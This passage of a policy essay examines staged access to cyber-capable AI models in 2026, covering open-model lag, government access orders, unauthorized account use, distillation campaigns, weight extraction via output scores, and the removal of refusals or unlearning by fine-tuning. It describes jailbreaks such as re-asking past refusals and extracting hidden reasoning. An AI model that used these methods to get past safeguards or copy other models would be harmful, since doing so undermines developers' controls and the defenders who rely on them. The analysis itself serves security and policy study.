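A patch also protects only those who install it. Hackaday reported that by mid-November 2026 Microsoft had released more than 5,100 security fixes that year, nearly 1,100 of them in November, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025. Administrators have to test and install all of these, while attackers can study each patch to learn where the flaw was. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) discusses "trailing-edge" organisations, whose defences lag behind those of their peers. These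 organisations are likely to benefit last from a head start, because a software company can write a patch but usually can't make them install it.

### How long the lead lasts

A restricted model loses its lead once anyone can download an equally good one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, measured how quickly this happens. The institute gave models 70 cybersecurity tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. It then matched each open-weight model with a closed model that had a similar success rate and compared their release dates. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months.

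AISI also tested the models on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025.

Other estimates are similar. In June, a senior AISI official, Andrew Strait, estimated five to seven months, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated four to eight months in December 2025, but for AI abilities in general and from external data. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber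 Defenders* looks at rival states instead of open models, and says most assessments suggest that China either has such abilities already or will have them in slightly less than a year.

Applying these figures to Mythos is risky. The open models AISI tested had caught up only with closed models from February or earlier, and the institute warns that its result does not predict how soon open models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If the lag of four to seven months holds, an open model would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. Anthropic forecasts that rival models will arrive between early December 2026 and early June 2027.

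When an equivalent open model arrives, safeguards and price will do little to slow attackers. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5.

The lead may be much shorter for a particular flaw, since a weaker model or a person can find it too. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, have seen several cases where AI tools found a flaw and another researcher then found it independently. In September, Garrity found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. In November, he found 1,670 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger.

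### A worked example

Suppose the bank from the earlier examples gets Mythos on release day and finds a flaw in an open-source library that its payment software uses. The head start that counts is the lag minus the time until users have installed the fix:

head start = lag − (time to find and confirm + time to write the patch + time to install it)

Suppose finding and confirming the flaw takes 30 days. A quick maintainer then writes the patch in 14 days, Anthropic's average. A slow one takes 90 days, the software industry's usual wait before the finder of a flaw makes it public. Users take another 45 days to install the patch, about as long as finders usually wait after a patch before publishing details. The whole repair takes 89 days with the quick maintainer and 165 with the slow one.

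| Lag and date of access | Quick maintainer | Slow maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (120 days), access on release day | 31 days to spare | 45 days late |
| 7 months (210 days), access on release day | 121 days to spare | 45 days to spare |
| 4 months, access 56 days after release | 25 days late | 101 days late |
| 7 months, access 56 days after release | 65 days to spare | 11 days late |

The 56 days run from the start of Project Glasswing on 7 April to its expansion on 2 June, when Anthropic invited many of the power, water and healthcare organisations. With a four-month lag, an organisation that joined then would be too late even with a quick maintainer. A late fix would still be better than none, but for a period attackers would have an equally good model while the flaw was still open.

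The calculation is optimistic in one respect, because attackers can study a patch as soon as it appears. Users are therefore at risk during the 45 days before they install it, even if no equivalent model exists. Installing patches sooner reduces that risk regardless of who gets the next model first.

### Leaks, and the organisations left out

Each new recipient is another possible source of a leak, and Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in two months. Hosted access limits the damage because recipients don't hold the model's weights. But they do hold long lists of unrepaired flaws, and an attacker who got such a list would not need the model. In November 2026 the research firm Calif published a serious Java flaw ahead of schedule because details had leaked, and Java's developers rushed out fixes that afternoon, according to another instalment of Hackaday's *This Week In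 Security* (2026). The same thing had happened a month earlier with a flaw in the programming language PHP.

Anthropic argues that organisations left out of its programme still benefit. When a partner repairs a browser or an operating system, everyone who installs the update is safer. This is a good argument for shared software, but it doesn't help an excluded bank with programs it wrote itself. Anthropic accepts that the need is much wider than its programme, and expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need the most advanced cybersecurity tools.

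Staged access also has commercial costs for companies left out. When Anthropic launched its preview, it promised $100 million in usage credits, mainly for Glasswing's participants. Their competitors outside the programme got neither the credits nor early experience with the model.

The argument is therefore strongest for a company that owns widely used software, employs people who can repair it and gets access on the first day. It is much weaker for organisations that get access later or depend on overstretched volunteers. An AI developer that wants to help these organisations would do better to pay for checking and patching than to give out more accounts. Anthropic has moved some way in this direction by supporting an open-source foundation's project that helps maintainers process reports.

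### Differential access

A year before Glasswing, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed a more general scheme called differential access. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers shape who can use AI's cyber abilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. It describes three approaches, which become stricter as the ability becomes more dangerous.

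- Promote Access suits lower-risk abilities. The developer makes them openly available and encourages strategically important defenders to adopt them.
- Manage Access is for medium-risk abilities. The developer controls distribution and gives certain defenders priority.
- Deny by Default is the strictest approach. Even here Ee and colleagues want defenders to come first, so that they can prepare for adversaries who acquire similar abilities.

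OpenAI's Daybreak looks like Manage Access, while Glasswing began closer to Deny by Default, with an exception for chosen defenders. The scheme improves on a simple head start because it ties restrictions to how dangerous an ability is rather than to a date. Once a good open model has the same ability, withholding it from honest users achieves little, and a developer could move it to a looser approach.

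In a 2026 article for Lawfare, members of the IAPS group judged that neither company had a concrete strategy for turning access into protection for the organisations that need it most. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt consider the companies' programmes too limited and want the US government to lead a larger effort. The government intervened in June 2026, but it mainly restricted access.

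### June 2026

On 2 June the White House published an executive order on advanced AI that set up a voluntary framework in which developers offer certain models to the government up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. According to RUSI, a classified threshold determines which models are covered. Anthropic announced the same day that it was expanding Glasswing, and a week later it released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards.

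On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut the models down for everyone rather than try to separate foreigners from Americans.

The dispute was partly about a jailbreak. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic understood that the government believed someone could get past the safeguard that stops Fable 5 from finding software flaws. The company replied that it had seen no evidence of a jailbreak that led to harm. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University who had reviewed an analysis of the research on Fable, told reporters that almost nobody in his industry believed the order had a factual basis, AsiaOne reported. At least 100 executives and experts wrote to the administration with concerns, according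 to The National.

On 26 June OpenAI said it would limit GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, roughly 20 at first. A few hours later Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 could return to a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. They numbered more than 100, according to a source quoted by The Indian Express, and many already belonged to Glasswing. These organisations no longer needed an export licence, even for employees who were not US citizens, but companies off the list still did.

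Fable 5 stayed offline for the time being, although it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. There is some logic to this, since the government knew who would use Mythos 5. Anyone could sign up for Fable 5, and the safeguards meant to make that acceptable were in dispute.

By October Anthropic was offering Fable 5.1 to the public, and by the end of November OpenAI was offering GPT-5.6 Sol to its ordinary customers with standard safeguards. On 6 October Anthropic also merged Glasswing into a larger Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. Anthropic and the US government together vet each member of the least restricted tier, and existing Glasswing members move into that tier, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

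At the start of December 2026, the companies again do most of the choosing. OpenAI assesses applications for Daybreak under its own rules, while the government is directly involved in Anthropic's top tier. The June executive order provides for voluntary review and does not require a licence for each release. But the Commerce order showed that the government can also use export controls at short notice against a model already on sale.

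### Who should choose

The administration's case rests on national security. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse the models. A government may know things about such services that a developer doesn't, and it loses no sales when a customer is turned away. Anthropic had also described its model as dangerous. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, complained that the company's chief executive had come to Washington and basically said he had created a cyber weapon. After that warning, it would have been strange for the government to let Anthropic alone decide who got access.

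OpenAI cooperated but called the preview a short-term step, warning that such a process would keep good tools from businesses, security professionals and international partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing. "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," he wrote, according to TechCentral. Altman has a commercial interest here, but testing a model is separate from approving its buyers. A government could test models and set general conditions for sale without seeing a list of customers.

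Critics mainly complained that nobody explained the lists. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech organisation, said outsiders had no idea how the government had made its selection and that the process gave it too much power, according to The Indian Express. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that appointees were deciding company by company, without a law or any oversight. An excluded bank could not tell whether it had failed a security test, been overlooked or lacked the right connections.

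Much of this applies to the developers as well. Anthropic invited its Glasswing partners, and OpenAI has turned down Daybreak applicants without an explanation or an appeal. RUSI asks both companies and governments who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what recourse an excluded organisation has. It contrasts the US order with the EU's AI Act, which also lets officials demand access to models but sets out their powers in a public law. RUSI proposes agreeing on minimum rules first, including published criteria for what triggers a review and what makes a partner trusted, and leaving formal standards for later. A government could publish the criteria and give applicants a chance to respond even if secrecy about a particular threat is justified.

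Delaying a release also carries risks. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the return of Mythos 5 a practical interim step, but warned that the longer US companies lacked a system for releasing new models widely, the more likely China was to catch up. On the head-start argument, the weeks a model spends waiting for approval are useful only if defenders are working with it during that time, and during the two-week shutdown nobody outside Anthropic could use Mythos 5 to fix anything.

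Allied countries had the least influence. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had reportedly joined Glasswing only weeks earlier, but the list of 26 June restored access to Mythos 5 only for US organisations. The State Department, asked whether the restrictions undermined its effort to build AI coalitions, told The National that protecting critical technologies was compatible with American dominance in them. This did not address the allies' worry about whether they could rely on the service.

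RUSI expects the episode to increase demand for national models and for open-weight ones, including Chinese models such as Qwen, which Singapore's national programme already builds on. British companies have announced plans for a "fully sovereign" model. A foreign bank now has another reason to want a copy in its own data centre, besides its rule against sending out customer records. But if the copy kept working after an order like the one of 12 June, the developer would have lost the power to withdraw it.

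## Copying a model through its answers or through someone else's account

With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights and can shut the model down, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The developer can still lose control in three ways. People it never approved can use the model through someone else's account. A recipient can train another model on the model's answers. If those answers include enough numerical detail, a recipient can also calculate some of the weights.

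### Unapproved users of Mythos Preview

A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that one of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and that the group used that person's credentials. They guessed the model's location using information that hackers had taken from the AI training start-up Mercor about Anthropic's past practices, according to Fortune (2026).

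The group used Mythos regularly for two weeks and still had access when Bloomberg published its story on 21 April. The story relied on one unnamed source, supported by documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. The source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity, a claim outsiders cannot check. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor and said it had detected no breach beyond the vendor's environment.

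This was a failure to control who got access, and nobody has reported that any weights were taken. Raluca Saceanu, who heads the security company SmartTech, said it was probably a misuse of access rather than a classic hack, according to The Insider's *Anthropic расследует утечку доступа к своей закрытой сверхмощной ИИ-модели*, citing the BBC. For those two weeks Anthropic did not decide who used the model and apparently did not notice what the group was doing, though it could still end the access once it knew. The contractor was an evaluator, the kind of recipient whose credentials worried Hurel and colleagues.

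Stolen keys have the same effect on models on general sale. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group who stole companies' AI keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

### How distillation copies abilities

Distillation trains one model (the student) on saved answers from another (the teacher). The student predicts the teacher's reply to each prompt piece by piece, and training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's wording more likely. After enough examples, the student responds to similar prompts in a similar way to the teacher.

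This process doesn't use the teacher's weights. The student has its own weights, and its size and design can differ from the teacher's. It learns only what the teacher's answers show, so a copyist who wants programming skill asks about programming. The filters around the teacher aren't copied, and the copyist can leave refusals out of the training data. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

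Answers are most useful for copying a model when they include its reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model with about three billion weights, either on questions with bare answers or on worked solutions from a commercial model. Each trained version then attempted school-level word problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH).

| Training of the small model | GSM8K | MATH |
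|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Solutions from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Solutions from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The worked solutions greatly improved the small model's score on the easier test. The model could probably already do some of the arithmetic and learned to write out its steps, so the jump may overstate how much ability it gained from the teacher. On the harder test, training on worked solutions scored only one to five percentage points higher than training on bare answers. A small student model can't learn everything from a strong teacher's output, but the companies that Anthropic accuses of copying have much larger student models.

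The main costs of copying a model through its answers are buying the answers and training the student model. At a hypothetical five cents per exchange (one prompt and one reply), a million exchanges would cost $50,000. The 151 million exchanges in the largest campaign that Anthropic has reported would cost about $7.6 million at that price. Copyists who use stolen payment cards or API keys pay less.

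### The campaigns of 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic said in February 2026 that others were distilling their models. Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. OpenAI and Anthropic blamed Chinese firms including DeepSeek, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the most detail. It reports over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. All three companies were trying to copy Claude's reasoning, programming or ability to use software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24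 hours.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. The companies reached it through proxy services, which resell access through large networks of accounts opened with false identities. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with those of ordinary customers.

Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that in June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest known attack, with 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The September threat report raised Alibaba's total considerably and added new cases. The daily averages below are calculated from that report's totals.

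| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Reasoning, programming, long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | Reasoning |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | Reasoning |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | Reasoning, cybersecurity |
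| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | Programming sessions |

These totals do not measure how much training data each company gained. Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work, and Moonshot is known to have saved only some of those exchanges. Zhipu used most of its traffic to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

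Two other companies obtained answers less directly. SenseTime paid data vendors for transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect customers' prompts and the models' answers.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September accusations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has rejected claims that its companies copy American models and has threatened countermeasures if the United States uses those claims to contain Chinese developers. The same article cites a report that the US company Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in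 its early training.

Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, using internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of this. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, supports the accusations and describes distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. But at least one of its claims is doubtful. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, although OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1.

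The agencies also say Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's threat report describes only one attempt on Fable, which Zhipu made and then abandoned. Perhaps Moonshot got its data from a reseller, or Anthropic left the case out. If the agencies are right, Moonshot learned from the restricted Mythos 5 through Fable, its public version, except where the safeguards blocked the answers.

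### How much ability a copy gains

Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can significantly improve a model's programming, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also says a student can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities from answers that contain little about either subject, because general reasoning carries over. It gives no figures for either claim. The second claim is more worrying for access tiers, since a developer could block every dangerous answer and still pass on some of the ability.

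In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as developers get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios. A company that depends on a rival's answers has a problem when the rival cuts it off, but the model it has already trained on them keeps its abilities.

The short lag that AISI measured between open and closed models fits either view. The open model in that comparison was GLM-5.2, made by Zhipu, one of the accused companies. The lag alone cannot show how much of GLM-5.2's skill came from copying and how much from Zhipu's own research.

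### Recovering weights from detailed answers

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered some of the weights of commercial language models by sending them queries and using a simple fact about the last step of the models' calculation.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each token, it condenses what it has read into a list of *h* numbers, called the hidden state, and *h* is the model's width. It then multiplies the hidden state by a table of weights, *W*, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

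scores = *W* × hidden state

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. The LLaMA models have 32,000 tokens but widths of 4,096 to 8,192. Each answer contains 32,000 scores, but they cannot vary freely because the model computes them all from a much shorter list of numbers, whose length is the width.

In a toy model with a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of two, one prompt gives the scores (1, 0, 1, 2, 1) and another gives (0, 1, 1, 1, −1). Every other answer must be a weighted sum of these two lists. A third prompt might give (2, 3, 5, 7, −1), which is twice the first list plus three times the second. Someone who sees only the scores can collect answers until each new one is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of independent answers, two in this case, is the model's width.

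Carlini and colleagues did the same with real models, allowing for rounding errors. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the number of independent answers stopped rising at 2,048, which is the model's true width.

An attacker can also use the collected scores to recover *W*, but not the exact version the developer used. Stretching or rotating every hidden state and adjusting *W* to compensate would leave the scores unchanged. Carlini and colleagues therefore recovered *W* × *G*, where *G* is an unknown table with *h* rows and *h* columns. After they corrected for *G* on open models, their errors were at least 100 times smaller than those of random weights.

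They then tried five OpenAI models, with the company's permission. They recovered the last layer of two models, but only estimated the cost of doing so for the other three, to keep those models' weights secure.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
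| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B it has about 262 million weights (32,000 × 8,192), or 0.4 per cent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered, and no obvious way to recover the earlier layers, whose calculations are more complicated than a single multiplication. But they had obtained precise information that the developer meant to keep secret, including the model's width, which helps a competitor guess its size.

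At the time, OpenAI's interface showed customers only the five most likely tokens, with their probabilities, and let them raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. An attacker could use the two features together to reconstruct the full list of scores. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them, to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers calculated that the attack was ten times cheaper for someone who could use both features in the same request. Preventing customers from combining them is a modest loss for honest users, but removing score adjustment altogether would hurt those who use it to keep answers within a fixed format.

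### What the defences achieve, and what they cost honest users

Anthropic can require suspicious accounts to verify who owns them, and it bans those that fail. These identity checks make fake accounts more expensive, but proxy services replace banned accounts quickly. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another pool. The checks don't stop people who use keys stolen from genuine customers, or companies that buy transcripts from a reseller. They would not have caught the Mythos group either, because the contractor's employee had permission to work with Anthropic's models. Most honest users face some inconvenience and lose some privacy, but those who can't produce acceptable documents lose their access.

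A rate limit on each account does little when a company spreads its requests across thousands of accounts. If the requests were spread evenly, Alibaba sent about 850 a day from each account at its peak, and Xiaomi sent about 13 a day from each of its 1,500 accounts. A cap of 100 a day would have cut Alibaba's traffic sharply but not affected Xiaomi's, and it would have interrupted any programmer who let Claude work through a long task. Anthropic instead looks for patterns across accounts, such as the same kind of prompt arriving tens of thousands of times. This is more promising, but the developer has to keep and examine customers' traffic, which a bank, for example, may not want.

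*Hidden reasoning.* Anthropic now gives users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. *The Distillation Game* found that a student model still gains some ability from summaries, though less than from full reasoning, and generally gains even less from answers alone. Those copying Claude have also tried to get the full text. One company tested more than 12,000 ways of asking for it, most of which failed, and used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Moonshot and DeepSeek found ways to make Claude turn a coded reference to its reasoning back into words. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the part of a conversation that comes before the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning prevents honest users from checking how the model reached an answer, and the editing restriction gives some programmers less control over the conversation.

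*Altered answers.* A developer can also make its model's reasoning text worse for training. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) had a teacher model reason normally and then rewrite the result. Student models, including the already capable Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, learned less from the rewritten text. When the researchers instead told the teacher to write reasoning that would be bad for training, the students' accuracy stayed within 3 per cent of normal.

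The three US agencies similarly recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copyists. This is risky for anyone the developer suspects by mistake. A bank that relied on the model to find holes in its payment software could receive a slightly worse answer, have no way to tell, and leave a hole open.

Such defences may work against a few thousand queries in the laboratory but may not hold against a campaign as large as Alibaba's. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) proposes stating how many queries the attacker can make, how many different prompts the attacker has, and whether the interface lets the attacker write the beginning of the model's answer.

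Anthropic says it has not observed any attempt to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. A network of thousands of fake accounts would be easy to notice among the few hundred organisations that Anthropic has vetted. An approved organisation could still save the model's answers and train another model on them, and its number of requests might not look unusual. A bank with 500 engineers who each send 40 requests a day would send 20,000 a day, the same as Xiaomi's average.

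Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skill. According to Anthropic, the safeguards spoiled the results, and Zhipu's staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US developer's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Fable's refusals made the skill harder to copy, though some of it might still be copied along with general reasoning. The refusals also make Fable less useful to honest security teams.

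## Limited versions and whether the missing abilities can be restored

Fable's refusals hindered Zhipu because Zhipu could not change Fable's weights. A bank that runs a limited version of a model in its own data centre can change that version's weights. If the limited version finds security holes but refuses to write exploits, how long that limit lasts depends mainly on how the developer made it.

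| How the developer makes it | What the recipient lacks | What adding it back takes |
|---|---|---|
| Train a smaller model | Some skill at nearly everything | Training a larger model, or distilling particular skills from one |
| Train the model to refuse | Only the model's willingness, since the ability is in the weights | A little fine-tuning |
| Suppress an ability after training ("unlearning") | Easy use of the ability, though much of it may remain in the weights | Usually dozens of fine-tuning steps, at most several hundred in outside tests |
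| Leave the relevant data out of training | The knowledge itself | Data that contain the knowledge, and possibly thousands of steps |

OpenAI used the first method when it released GPT-2 in four sizes. The method is crude, but a recipient cannot turn a small model into the full one with a little fine-tuning. Small models can still do more than their published scores suggest. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that a few training examples and longer reasoning can raise a model well above its advertised performance.

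### Refusals and unlearning

A little fine-tuning can remove refusals because the model already has the ability to answer, and the training examples don't have to teach it any chemistry or programming. According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, researchers found that refusals are concentrated in the first few tokens of an answer.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, fine-tuned two open models on sets of 100 harmful examples. On one set, the share of requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully rose from 1 per cent before training to 74 per cent afterwards. For Qwen3-14B the share rose from 4 to 55 per cent. The researchers tested each model on the set they had trained it on, so the figures may overstate how far the change spread to other requests.

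OpenAI's own products support the same conclusion. Further training turned GPT-5.6 Sol into GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses far fewer requests but is only slightly more skilled. A bank has far less data and expertise than OpenAI, but a bank with a readable copy of GPT-5.6 Sol would start from the same weights.

Unlearning is meant to change the model more deeply. The developer trains the finished model until it does badly on a chosen subject, ideally as if it had never been trained on it. Casper and colleagues report that others can undo the best current methods within dozens of fine-tuning steps, each of which processes a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights once. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* gives a similar estimate of dozens of examples and a matter of minutes.

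Papers by some developers of these methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the best result that Casper and colleagues know of from outside testers is several hundred training steps. One step usually covers several examples, so the gap is smaller than it looks. The methods that last longest also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

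These failures probably happen because a model's knowledge is hard to remove after training. Some researchers have instead tried teaching models false information about dangerous procedures. So far this has been hard to do at scale, and the false beliefs don't reliably carry over to new questions.

### Deep Ignorance

Models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from trillions of tokens of text. If the developer removes a subject from that text, someone who wants the model to have the missing ability has to find material on the subject and train the model until it can use that knowledge.

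In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with and without text on dual-use biology, which could help people make either medicines or weapons. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. According to Casper and colleagues, the models trained without the text withstood thousands of fine-tuning steps. The UK AI Security Institute says that filtering the data was over ten times more effective than defences added after training, with no significant loss of performance.

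Filtering also took less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the model. Its main drawback was that it discarded many harmless documents too. Both descriptions of the results come from people involved in the work, since the institute took part in it and O'Brien is also an author of the survey.

Thousands of training steps may still not be much of an obstacle, since Casper and colleagues estimate that such an attack might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training material could be harder than paying for the processors, but they say it is unclear how much this would hold anyone back. *Deep Ignorance* therefore improves greatly on unlearning, but it does not show that a determined organisation would fail to restore the missing abilities.

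The filtered model could also answer questions about biological threats without further training when O'Brien and colleagues put a text containing the answer, such as a textbook or a scientific paper, into the prompt. A recipient who runs the model on their own machines can connect it to a search engine, and the developer can't see what the model looks up. The model may be worse at searching than one that knows the subject, as human beginners are worse than experts, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

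An unlearning method stopped the model from using supplied texts until someone fine-tuned it. A developer could combine unlearning with filtering, but a recipient who can train the model would first remove the protection against supplied texts. According to the survey, nobody has yet found a defence against supplied texts that also withstands fine-tuning.

### Which abilities a developer can leave out

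Other results on filtering are mixed, even within biology. Chen and colleagues (2025) also used it to reduce a model's knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, but Wallace and colleagues (2025) found it ineffective when they applied it to gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the method matter, but cases are hard to compare because developers often don't publish how much data they removed.

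The survey concludes that filtering is more durable when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It works less well for general tendencies, such as producing insults, and for niche scientific topics, for which the survey cites Wei and colleagues (2025). Removing only a narrow subject may leave enough related knowledge for fine-tuning to build on, though the survey does not establish the cause.

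Thinking Machines, a US developer of open-weight models, suggests that removing documents from the training data succeeded in biology because much dangerous biological knowledge consists of specific findings, such as which conditions make a procedure work. A model learns these findings from particular documents, and without those documents it may be unable to work them out. The company adds that a sufficiently capable model might still work them out by general reasoning.

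Cybersecurity is a much worse candidate, because attackers and defenders need the same skills. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem. A developer that removed every text about attacks would probably make the model safer but also much worse at the bank's task.

Filtering also has to happen before training, so a developer can't apply it to a finished Mythos and deliver the result to the bank, though it can add refusals that way. It has to train a separate model, and it may learn only at the end of a long, expensive run that the filter missed too much. Companies therefore have a strong reason to prefer one model with different safeguards for each tier, as with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

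### Weights that run normally but resist training

The defences so far target particular subjects. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (May 2026), Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple try instead to make any further training expensive.

The method relies on a difference between running a model and training it. When a model answers a question, the software can discard each intermediate result once the next calculation has used it. In training, it normally keeps these results because it works backwards through them to calculate how to adjust each weight. Sakamoto and colleagues replace one block of calculation in every layer with a chain of about 140 small ones. They train the chain, which has about as many weights as the block, to give nearly the same output. Anyone who trains the new model has to store or recalculate the results for every link.

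They define the strength of a lock by a factor κ (kappa):

cost of adapting the locked model ≥ κ × cost of adapting the original

Both quantities are measured in processor time, for the same task and level of performance. The attacker knows how the lock works and may use whichever available method takes the least processor time, but doesn't have enough to train or distil a comparable model from scratch. No lock can stop someone who does, since distillation needs only the model's outputs.

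For the simplest attack, the paper shows that under certain assumptions κ grows at least in proportion to the model's width divided by the width of the small calculations. In one of the paper's models, this ratio is 2,048 ÷ 64 = 32. The proof leaves out constant factors, so this does not mean that training will take 32 times as much computation. An attacker can also save memory by recalculating results instead of storing them, which adds about a third to the computation.

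In the main experiment, Sakamoto and colleagues locked Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with about 600 million weights, and fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text. The locked model needed 4.8 times as much text to reach its best score as the unlocked model needed to match it. Including the recalculation, the locked model needed at least 6.4 times as much computation, and it never reached the unlocked model's best score. It took 109 times as much processor time, but they consider that figure too high because it includes a slowdown in running the model that better software would reduce.

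A recipient could also remove the lock by training ordinary blocks to imitate the chains. Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that this takes about 50 times as much compute as a baseline fine-tuning run of 5,000 steps. They call the estimate a lower bound because the recovered model was still improving when they stopped. Recovery was also less efficient without the text they had used to lock the model, which an attacker usually won't have.

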